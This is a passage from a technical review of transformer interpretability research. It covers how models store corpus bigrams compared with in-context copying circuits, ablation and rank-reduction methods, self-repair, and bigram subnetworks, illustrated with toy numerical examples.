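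The snippets may also have added little to what ordinary text already provides. With GPT-2's tokenizer, 1,024-token texts from the Pile have an average frequency of 0.67 and an average reliability of 0.54, already far beyond the boundary found with generated text. The reversed snippets contained a pattern that is rare in ordinary text, but they produced hardly any heads that copy backwards, with a highest score of about 0.04 out of 1. Adding a predictable pattern to the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a matching circuit will form.

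## When removing weights improves predictions

To find out which weights learn corpus bigrams and which learn in-context ones, Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer on their artificial language, where only the successors of a few trigger characters change from one sequence to the next. Each layer has one attention head, and the embeddings, the unembedding and several other matrices keep their random starting values. Training changes only four matrices:

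| Matrix | Location | What it needs to learn |
|---|---|---|
| $W_F$ | Feed-forward layer | Corpus bigrams |
| $W_O^2$ | Second head | Raise the score of the attended token |
| $W_K^2$ | Second head | Attend to tokens that followed the current token earlier |
| $W_K^1$ | First head | Attend to the previous token |

Long random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so a single matrix can store a separate value for every pair of tokens. The bigram table would have the form

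$$W_F = \sum_{i,j} \ln \pi(j \mid i)\; w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$$

where $\pi(j \mid i)$ is the corpus bigram probability, $w_E(i)$ the embedding of token $i$, and $w_U(j)$ the vector that the unembedding uses to score token $j$. Multiplying this matrix by the embedding of one token picks out that token's row of log-probabilities, and softmax turns them back into probabilities.

When the researchers trained all four matrices together, predictions from $W_F$ alone soon resembled the corpus bigrams, and the loss on ordinary characters fell quickly. $W_O^2$ also improved early, but this did little for the triggers until the heads had learned where to attend.

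A second experiment showed the order in which the parts of the induction circuit are learned. The researchers removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the successors of triggers, and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing until $W_O^2$ had learned. $W_O^2$ could learn while attention was still nearly uniform because the correct successor has always appeared earlier in the sequence, so even an average over the whole text contains some evidence for it. $W_K^2$ was then easier to learn than $W_K^1$. The model therefore learns the corpus bigrams first, then what the second head should write, then where that head should attend, and finally the previous-token head.

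In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, previous-token heads formed before induction heads, perhaps because attending to the previous token also helps predict common sequences in natural text. In this artificial language, it helps only with induction.

The design also limits what the experiment can show about where the model stores bigrams. The embedding and unembedding are frozen, so the direct path can't learn the bigram table, and the feed-forward layer is the obvious place left for it.

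The model adds the scores from the two sources, so they can conflict. If the triggers are the same in every sequence, $W_F$ can leave them out. If they vary, the model has to infer from the context whether a character is a trigger. It often predicted the copied character, but tended to rely on the corpus bigrams when that character was also one of the most likely successors in the corpus. This makes sense because a "t" followed by "q" is probably a trigger, whereas "th" is ordinary English.

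### A table that outweighs the circuit

When a model has such a conflict, removing some of its weights can make it more accurate. In the four-token language with one successor of A per document, the corpus table gives B a score 0.69 higher than C or D after every A. Suppose that a copying circuit adds 0.5 to the score of the document's own successor once it has appeared. In the B documents, the model correctly chooses B. In the C documents, B has 0.69 and C has 0.5, so the model wrongly chooses B, and it makes the same mistake in the D documents. Its accuracy at these positions is 50%.

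If we remove the table's preference for B, the document's own successor is 0.5 ahead in every document, and accuracy rises to 100%. But the model has gained no new ability. The circuit had already lowered the loss at these positions from 1.040 to 0.755 nats. Top-1 accuracy didn't show this improvement because the circuit's 0.5 boost to the document's successor was smaller than the table's 0.69 preference for B.

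The loss rises slightly after the cut, from 0.755 to 0.794 nats. The correct token's probability rises from 35% to 45% in the C and D documents, but it drops from 62% to 45% in the B documents, which are half of the total. At the first A of a document, where there is nothing to copy yet, accuracy falls from 50% to 33%. A test limited to later positions in C and D documents would miss both drops and show an improvement in loss as well as accuracy.

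### Dropping a feed-forward layer

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) built a similar conflict into the training data. Each sequence has its own target token, which follows a trigger half of the time. The rest of the time, a "noise" token that is the same in all sequences follows the trigger. The noise token corresponds to "the" in "John gave a book to the", where a name from the context would also fit.

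A two-layer transformer correctly learned to predict the noise token with a probability of about 0.5. Removing the second feed-forward layer after training raised the average probability of the sequence's own target to about 0.98. The second attention head had learned to attend to earlier copies of the target and skip the noise token, so the remaining circuit copied the target with almost no noise.

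Whether this is an improvement depends on the test. Chen and colleagues tested the model on sequences without noise, where the truncated model's probability of 0.98 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.02 nats, compared with 0.69 for the full model. On sequences like those used in training, the noise token would still appear half the time, and the truncated model gives it a probability of at most 0.02. Its average loss would be about 1.97 nats or more, while the full model's would stay at 0.69.

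The result also depends on which layer is removed. Without the first feed-forward layer, the model predicted the noise token with high probability. When the second feed-forward layer was linear, removing either layer helped, but removing the first helped more. In a model without any feed-forward layers, the attention weights had to store the noise association as well. Truncating one of those matrices to 5% of its rank helped a little, but truncating it to 1% ruined the predictions.

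Chen and colleagues also tried a task in which the model must determine which of two tokens has followed the trigger less often. Removing the last feed-forward layer improved test accuracy in all the models they trained with plain gradient descent, which had three to seven layers.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns the association

In the two-layer model, the noise token's probability came close to one within about five training steps, long before the model had learned to copy. To explain this, Chen and colleagues analyzed the first gradient step in a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both initialized to zero.

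Let $N$ be the number of ordinary tokens and $\alpha$ the probability of noise after the trigger. At first, the model gives each of the $N+1$ tokens the same probability. The feed-forward layer reads only the current token, which is always the trigger at the position being tested. Training changes the scores it gives after the trigger in proportion to

$$\alpha - \frac{1}{N+1} \;\text{ for noise}, \qquad \frac{1-\alpha}{N} - \frac{1}{N+1} \;\text{ for any other token}$$

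With 65 ordinary tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, these are 0.485 and −0.007. The noise token gets a strong push because it is the same in every sequence, while the targets differ between sequences and split the other half of the probability.

The attention layer initially averages over the whole text, so any one token makes up only about $1/N$ of its input. After one step, the layer therefore adds only about $\alpha/N$ to the noise token's lead, or 0.008 at the same learning rate. Its gradient is also noisier. The number of training sequences needed to learn the noise association reliably grows linearly with vocabulary size for the attention layer, but only logarithmically for the feed-forward layer.

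Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise, the gradient favours attention to the correct targets over noise tokens. Chen and colleagues prove this for a single step with unlimited data, and one of their derivations assumes that the noise token is rarer than other tokens. They note that the result would reverse if the noise token were more common. This significantly limits the comparison with natural language, where "the" is more common than almost any name.

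The argument for the first step relies only on the feed-forward layer receiving the current token without having to separate it from an average. The direct path in an ordinary transformer has the same advantage, but Chen and colleagues also froze the embeddings, so their experiments can't show how much of the bigram statistics each would learn.

### Rank reduction in language models

The idea of truncating feed-forward layers came from *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), which split weight matrices into components ordered by strength and removed the weakest ones, a method called rank reduction. Reducing a single layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised its top-1 accuracy on questions about facts, such as a person's mother tongue, from 13.3% to 24.1%. The gains were mostly on facts that are rare in the training data. When the reduction corrected an answer, the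 original answer was usually a frequent word such as "the" or "of".

On its training data, however, the model became slightly worse. When the researchers reduced a feed-forward input matrix, the model's perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) rose from 4.8 to 5.0, which means the loss increased by about 0.04 nats per token. As in the four-token example, accuracy improved on a selected set of positions while the average loss rose.

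Chen and colleagues applied rank reduction to Pythia-1B, keeping about 1% of the rank of one feed-forward matrix. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probabilities changed as follows:

| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |

The full model isn't wrong here, because it continues with "the north of Spain". The example doesn't show a model relying on context instead of corpus statistics, since "Spain" isn't in the prompt and the model must have learned its connection with "Madrid" from the corpus. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such facts could count as corpus associations, but they class them as reasoning because the model has to combine words from the prompt.

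The other test bears more directly on the question of statistics and circuits. In prompts such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the answer, "Mary", has to come from the context. It isn't an in-context bigram, since "to Mary" hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt, but earlier research found a circuit of attention heads that selects the right name. At training step 14,000, truncation increased the ratio of the name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 on 100 such prompts.

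Earlier checkpoints support the view that "the" comes from a corpus bigram. The model consistently predicted "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000, and it started predicting the right name only after step 2,000. In three Pythia models, "the" also became one of the top predictions after about 10 steps when the whole input was a single preposition. The models had no other context to use, so they must have learned this from the corpus.

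The results on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, were mixed. The table shows accuracy before and after truncation, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained:

| Examples in prompt | Phi-3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 44.7% → 46.1% |
| 2 | 72.2% → 74.4% | 50.0% → 50.7% |
| 4 | 78.2% → 77.0% | 57.6% → 55.9% |
| 8 | 82.7% → 82.3% | 56.0% → 53.8% |

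Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may remove misleading corpus associations. But if those associations impaired the models' reasoning in general, truncation should also help when the prompt includes eight examples. The pattern could equally mean that truncation helps with something the models already learn from the extra examples, such as the expected form of an answer.

### A higher score from a worse model

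A measure of learning from context can also rise when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads raised the in-context score of their small models without feed-forward layers. They suggest that when a removal damages what they call "normal prediction", in-context learning can make up for part of the loss. This can happen only where the text contains something to copy.

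Suppose a head helps the model complete common names. Removing it raises the loss by 0.3 nats at the 50th token, where few names have appeared yet. By the 500th token, many names have appeared and the induction heads can copy them, so the loss rises by only 0.1 nats. The in-context score therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.6 nats even though both predictions are worse. Reporting the two losses separately would distinguish this from a real improvement.

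### Choosing a replacement value

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else. Olsson and colleagues used zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resampling uses its output on another input, chosen at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which any of these replacements can harm a prediction: deletion, where the model loses information it needs, and "spoofing", where the replacement carries misleading information or conflicts with what the rest of the model has computed.

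The corpus table for the four-token language shows how much the choice can matter. In the version with one-number embeddings, the table's scores for A, B, C and D are −10, 0.69, 0 and 0 after A, with the signs reversed after any other token. With the same copying circuit as before, replacing the table's output at positions after A gives these results:

| Replacement | Accuracy | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
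| None | 50% | 0.755 |
| Zero | 100% | 1.037 |
| Mean over the whole text | 100% | 1.037 |
| Mean over positions after A | 50% | 0.755 |
| Output at a random position | 25% | 5.30 |

Replacing the scores with zeros removes the preference for B but also the rule that A never follows itself, so the loss rises more than in the earlier example. The mean over the whole text is also zero, because the positive and negative scores cancel, so it has the same effect. Using the mean over positions after A changes nothing. Scores taken from a random position come from a token other than A half of the time, and the model then confidently predicts A, which is always wrong. Depending on the method, the same table seems to hurt accuracy, make no difference, or be essential.

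Zero ablation can exaggerate a component's role in predicting particular token pairs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that it removes both a head's average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a component only raises the scores of frequent words by the same amount in every context, zeroing it will increase the loss. This could look as if a bigram table had been removed when only unigram statistics are missing. Zeroing can also harm predictions for reasons unrelated to any token statistic. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even an irrelevant component may give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive.

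Mean ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a statistic that all the test inputs share. The prompts about Mary and John all end in "to". Any part of a layer's output that depends only on this last word is the same for every prompt, so averaging preserves it. A researcher could replace the layer that stores "to the" with its mean, see no change in the probability of "the", and wrongly conclude that the bigram is stored elsewhere. If zero ablation changes a prediction and mean ablation doesn't, one likely reason is that the layer adds the same preference to every prompt.

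Resampling from the same prompts also preserves a bigram the prompts share, while resampling from ordinary text replaces it with another word's bigrams. In the second case, the damage may come from the new statistics instead of the missing ones.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least. They compared it with three common methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. Most of the damage measured with those three methods therefore comes from spoofing. But optimal ablation would also miss a bigram that all the prompts share, because the best constant would be the component's usual output.

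The choice of replacement values matters even more when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the circuit preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when the rest of the model was replaced with zeros, 5% with means, and 3% with resampled values. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the three methods gave results within seven percentage points of each other. Testing with zeros alone could therefore make a circuit seem far more self-sufficient than it is and understate the role of the statistics stored in the rest of the model.

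### Compensation by later layers

Even a well-chosen replacement doesn't isolate a component, because later layers respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another layer compensates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when single heads are ablated, on ordinary training text and across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, though on some it more than made up for the loss.

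Part of the compensation comes from the final normalization step, which rescales the running sum before the model computes its scores. If a head contributes a vector of length 3 and everything else adds up to a perpendicular vector of length 4, the sum has length 5. Without the head, the sum has length 4, so normalization makes the remaining contributions 25% larger. This makes the model more confident in whatever the other components predict, but doesn't change how they rank the possible tokens. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that contribute to the compensation.

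When we remove a component, others can compensate and hide its role. If we remove a head that stores common token pairs and other components supply the same pairs, the loss barely changes and the head seems to hold no corpus statistics. If other heads take over from a removed induction head, copying seems to matter less than it does, and we may attribute too much to corpus statistics. When other components overcompensate, removing a component can improve a prediction even though the component wasn't storing anything harmful.

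*The Hydra Effect* suggests another explanation for the gains from truncating late feed-forward layers. These layers tend to lower the score of the most probable token, so removing them could raise that token's probability without removing any bigrams. This can't explain the Madrid example, where the most probable token was "the" and its probability fell from 0.499 to 0.027. But in the prompts about Mary and John, the right name was ahead of "the" before truncation, so some of its increased lead could come from this effect.

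## Finding the bigram table inside a trained model

To remove corpus bigrams from a model cleanly, researchers first need to know which weights hold them. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for the smallest set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all the other weights are zero. They call this set a bigram subnetwork, and they found one in each of the eight GPT-2 and Pythia transformers they tried, which had 70 million to a billion parameters.

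### How the search works

The search method, continuous sparsification, comes from *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2020). It leaves the model's weights unchanged and multiplies each one by a mask value between 0 and 1, so a value of 0 removes the weight and a value of 1 keeps it. The mask value of weight $i$ is

$$M_i = \sigma(m_i / \tau)$$

where $m_i$ is a trainable number, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ falls slightly at every step. Training adjusts the numbers $m_i$ to minimize

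$$\text{CrossEntropy}\bigl(P_{\text{bigram}},\ \text{masked model}\bigr) + \lambda\,\overline{M}$$

Here $\overline{M}$ is the average mask value. The cross-entropy is lowest when the masked model's predictions match the bigram table, and the other term penalizes every weight that stays. With $\lambda = 100$, keeping 1% of the weights adds as much to the loss as one extra nat of cross-entropy.

All mask values start at 0.5. As the temperature falls, $\sigma$ becomes steeper and the values move towards 0 or 1. Chang and Bergen divided the temperature by 1.001 at each step. If the temperature starts at 1, an $m_i$ of 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51 at first and 0.999 after 5,000 steps. They stopped when nearly all the values were close to 0 or 1, usually after 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and then rounded the values.

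The search covered only the attention and feed-forward layers. The embedding, the unembedding and the normalization parameters always stayed in the model.

### Fit and size

To measure the fit, Chang and Bergen used surprisal, which is the loss on a single token. They correlated each subnetwork's surprisals on English web text with those of the bigram table. For closer study, they picked subnetworks that were as small as possible without a notable drop in this correlation:

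| Model | Weights kept | Share of searched weights | Correlation with bigrams | Same for full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.90 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.73 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |
| Pythia 160M | 7.24 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.38 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |

With more weights, the correlation rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. It levelled off at about 10 million weights regardless of the model's size, so larger models need a smaller share of their weights.

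Like Michaelov and colleagues' regression, this correlation ignores any constant difference between the two sets of values, so it can hide a poor match. In the first version of the four-token language, every token's unigram surprisal is 0.693 nats higher than its bigram surprisal. A model that predicts from unigram frequencies alone would therefore have a correlation of 1 with the bigram table, although its loss is 1.213 nats instead of 0.520. The search minimizes cross-entropy, which doesn't have this flaw, and Chang and Bergen found similar patterns when they compared cross-entropies. Still, the 0.95 correlation would be easier to interpret next to the result for unigrams alone on the same text.

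### What the embeddings contribute

The 0.17% for Pythia 1B excludes the embedding and unembedding, which contain about 200 million weights. The subnetwork uses all of these weights and almost certainly needs them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) counts about 130 million different bigrams in a corpus of web text split into GPT-2's tokens, 33 million of which occur more than five times. The 1.4 million weights that make up the 0.17% are far too few to store a separate value for each bigram.

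Chang and Bergen tested how much the search depends on the embeddings by giving parts of the model random weights. In the table, "embeddings" includes the unembedding, and "GPT-2 small" is a retrained version from Chang, Tu and Bergen's earlier study of learning curves:

| Parts available | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layers, trained embeddings | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
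| Random layers, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Random layers, random embeddings | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| No layers, trained embeddings | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Fitted linear map between trained embeddings | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

The direct path alone predicts bigrams poorly, so these models don't keep the whole bigram table there, unlike a model with no layers, which has to.

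A bigger problem for the idea of a bigram mechanism is that the search finds an equally good subnetwork in random, untrained layers if the embeddings come from a trained model. Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore no evidence that training put one into the layers.

Keeping some random weights and dropping the rest is itself a way to compute something. In the four-token language, B should score 0.69 higher than C after A. Suppose five random weights could contribute to this difference: 0.5, −0.3, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2. Keeping only the first and last gives 0.7, which is very close to 0.69. Five weights allow 32 possible selections, and a real layer has millions of weights. The search also gets a lot of guidance from the bigram table, which is its target. Each step used 32 texts of 128 tokens, so a search of 5,000 to 10,000 steps uses 20 to 40 million tokens.

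For these tests, though, Chang and Bergen set $\lambda$ to zero, and without a penalty most searches keep about half of the weights. The tests therefore don't show that 0.17% of a random model's weights would be enough. Repeating the search in random layers with trained embeddings and a strong penalty would settle this. If it needed many more weights than the search in trained layers, training must have made the bigram table easier to extract.

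### Where the weights lie

In every model that Chang and Bergen examined closely, the first feed-forward layer holds the largest share of the subnetwork. At the end of Pythia 1B's training, 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights are in feed-forward layers. Another 11.6% are in the attention matrices that determine what a head writes, and 6.3% are in those that determine where it attends. It makes sense that the share for where a head attends is the smallest, because a bigram prediction depends only on the current token.

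But the first feed-forward layer also holds the largest share in a model with random weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that this comes from the architecture and the training objective, possibly because gradients are larger in early layers. The location is therefore weak evidence of where a model learns to store bigrams.

They also examined how the first layer changes the vectors passing through it. At each layer, they fitted one linear map from the current vectors back to the token embeddings and another to the model's final vectors, then measured the median angle by which each map rotates its input. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the angle to the embeddings from 0 to 56 degrees and reduces the angle to the final vectors from 71 to 46 degrees. The vectors thus stop resembling the current token and begin to resemble a prediction of the next one. The bigram subnetworks reproduce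 this change, and do so much more than random subnetworks of the same size.

This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Any set of weights that turns the current token into a prediction must rotate the vectors somewhere, and many of the weights this search finds are in the first layer. A random subnetwork barely changes the vectors, so it is a weak baseline. A bigram subnetwork found in random layers would be a better baseline.

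### Removing the subnetwork

The ablation tests come closer to the question of whether the model uses these weights. Chang and Bergen set the bigram subnetwork to zero, left the rest of the model intact, and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of new text. They compared the result with two other removals:

- a random set with the same number of weights in each part of each layer
- an "optimal" set, which they found with the same search but with the full model's predictions as the target instead of the bigram table

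Removing the random set had almost no effect. Removing the bigram subnetwork raised the loss about as much as removing the optimal set, and sometimes more, even though the optimal sets were larger. The search doesn't give exact control over the number of weights, so the difference in size varies. The optimal set was 28% larger in GPT-2 small and more than five times as large in Pythia 1B.

The damage also showed in the text the models produced. Given "This is a sentence that", the damaged GPT-2 large wrote only line breaks. After the random removal, the model continued with a coherent passage about European privacy law. The bigram subnetwork on its own produced strings of common pairs, such as "the best way to the best possible".

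The model clearly depends on these weights, but it may not depend on them for bigrams. A model that had lost only its bigram table should still be able to copy a name from earlier in the text or keep to a topic. Chang and Bergen say that removing a circuit should ideally remove its behaviour and leave the others in place. Here almost no behaviour was left, probably because zeroing weights in the first layer disrupts the input to every later one. It would help to report the rise in loss separately for tokens that the bigram table predicts well and for tokens that can be predicted only from the wider context.

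The random set is also a weaker control than its matching number of weights suggests, because those weights may be much smaller in magnitude. A search for as few weights as possible tends to select large ones. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, the largest 0.17% account for 2% of the sum of squares. Removing other weights of similar magnitude from the same layers would show how much of the damage comes from magnitude alone.

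The bigram and optimal sets overlap considerably. The optimal set contains 38% of the bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B, 15 times the chance level, and 14% in GPT-2 small, 7 times the chance level. The overlap is informative because the search for the optimal set never used the bigram table. However, the two searches had nearly the same target, since the predictions of very small optimal sets correlate more strongly with the bigram table than with the full model. The overlap shows that the searches find similar solutions when they start from the same weights, which could also happen in a model with random layers.

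The optimal sets resemble the bigram table, which suggests that predicting bigrams is one of the most efficient ways to lower the loss when a model can keep only a few of its weights. Early training also favours bigrams, although there the limit is the number of steps rather than the number of weights.

### The subnetwork during training

A model may still contain bigram information after its outputs stop resembling corpus bigrams early in training. Chang and Bergen repeated the search on 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B and estimated how well a subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reproduce the bigram table at each one. The correlation peaked at 0.949 around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. It then declined to 0.919 by the end of training at step 143,000. Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small followed the same pattern.

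Chang and Bergen conclude that models keep learning bigrams after their outputs have shifted to reflect longer contexts. They suggest that later training reuses some of the same weights for more complex predictions, which makes the bigram table harder to extract. Later in training, the subnetworks also span more layers and include more attention weights.

The embeddings also complicate this explanation, because they change throughout training and good embeddings are enough for the search to succeed in random layers. The peak at step 4,000 could therefore reflect embeddings that were especially well suited to bigrams then. Combining each checkpoint's embeddings with the same random layers would distinguish the two explanations.

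### A statistic that needs components

Despite these doubts, the experiments make it harder to treat statistics and circuits as competing explanations. The corpus bigram is a statistic of the text, but a model can use it only if some of its components turn the current token into the right scores for the next one. In these models, the direct path and a small set of layer weights together come close to reproducing the bigram table, but neither is enough alone. Similarly, an induction head is a component that lets a model use the bigrams in its context.

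Chang and Bergen prefer the word "subnetwork" to "circuit" because the weights don't necessarily belong to particular heads and layers that each perform one step. They propose using the subnetwork as a foundation for studying circuits. For example, researchers could add an induction head to it and check whether the predictions change from corpus bigrams to copying. This could show what the head can do without the rest of the full model, whereas removing the head from a full model shows whether the model needs it.

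Chang and Bergen don't claim that the subnetwork is unique, and for this purpose it doesn't need to be. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) gives some reason to expect alternatives. It reports training 20 random subsets of a language model's weights, each containing 1% of them, to solve mathematical problems. Nearly all the subsets did at least as well as the fully trained model, although any two had almost no weights in common. The comparison is loose because training changed those weights, whereas the search for bigrams only selects existing ones.

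Uniqueness matters more if the aim is to find the mechanism the model itself uses. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that removing all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once is too weak a test. Suppose one part adds 2 to a token's score and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both seem unnecessary, but removing either alone changes the prediction. Braun and colleagues therefore require that the unnecessary parts be removable in any combination.

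This standard is hard to meet. Researchers split a model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active components, of which only about 205 matter for a typical token. They then used an optimizer to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary components. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimizer steps and 25 after 160.

A bigram subnetwork can't pass this test on ordinary text, because restoring other weights should make the model use the context. A one-token text has no other context, so the full model's prediction there should be fairly close to the bigram table's. If the subnetwork is the mechanism behind that prediction, the prediction should stay roughly the same whichever other weights researchers restore.

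### Reading the table from the weights

One could instead skip the search and calculate the table from the weights, as one can in a model with no layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows the problem with doing this when a model has even one layer. The study's transformer has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so every output score is an exact sum of contributions from the direct path, the attention heads and the feed-forward layer.

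The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN", although none of the three paths scores "E" highest. The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path (which in this model also includes the token's position), "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the feed-forward path. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all three.

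The contribution of "IN" alone to the direct path should look like one row of a bigram table, but its largest entry is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read the model's bigrams from its weights would list this pair first.

Such entries arise because the model's embedding and unembedding have only 2.1 million weights to represent a table of 16.8 million entries. Suppose a model has to store five unrelated token pairs in two-dimensional vectors. It can space the five directions 72 degrees apart. Each token then raises the score of its own successor by 1, but also raises the successors of its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers the other two by 0.81. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these side effects interference weights. They trained small models to imitate a known set of connections, and in the more realistic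 version the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights is not enough to remove the interference.

To separate useful entries from noise, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. Effectiveness estimates how much an entry changes the model's predictions. For an entry $w$ that links the current token to the score of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr]$$

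where $s$ is 1 if the current token is the one in question and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the model's probability for $j$. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the entry is missing, so it is negative if the entry does harm.

Suppose "IN" adds 1 to the score of "E", which has a probability of 0.3 and follows "IN" 30% of the time. Suppose "IN" also adds 3 to the score of "utions", which has a probability of 0.0001 and never follows it. The effectiveness per occurrence of "IN" is 0.105 for "E" and 0.00045 for "utions". Removing the entry for "E" raises the loss by 0.09 nats, while removing the one for "utions" lowers it by 0.0001 nats. The larger entry has little effect on the loss because "utions" remains improbable given the rest of the model.

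The measurements on the real model agree with this account. The "utions" entry for "IN" is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective entries. When Turner and colleagues ranked the entries by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, both plausible continuations in capitalized text.

Effectiveness doesn't completely separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights are nearly all helpful, but the middle of the range includes both. Helpfulness is a more direct measure, but its sign is hard to determine because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. For a sample of weights from the whole model, the researchers averaged helpfulness over a billion tokens.

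They also tried to simplify the model by removing ineffective connections. Splitting the feed-forward layer's computation into 4,096 features gave them 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, far more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. Nearly half the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, so a better ranking would probably not shorten the list much.

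Reading the weights therefore saves less work than it might seem to when looking for corpus bigrams. The direct-path table describes a real part of the computation, but its entries make sense only alongside the other paths and data on which tokens actually follow each other. When Olah and colleagues trained two small models from different random starting weights, the real weights were similar in both, while the interference weights were unrelated. Researchers could run a similar check on two language models with the same vocabulary, because their direct-path tables have the same rows and columns and can be compared entry by entry. A link like the one from "IN" to "utions" would probably appear in only one of them.
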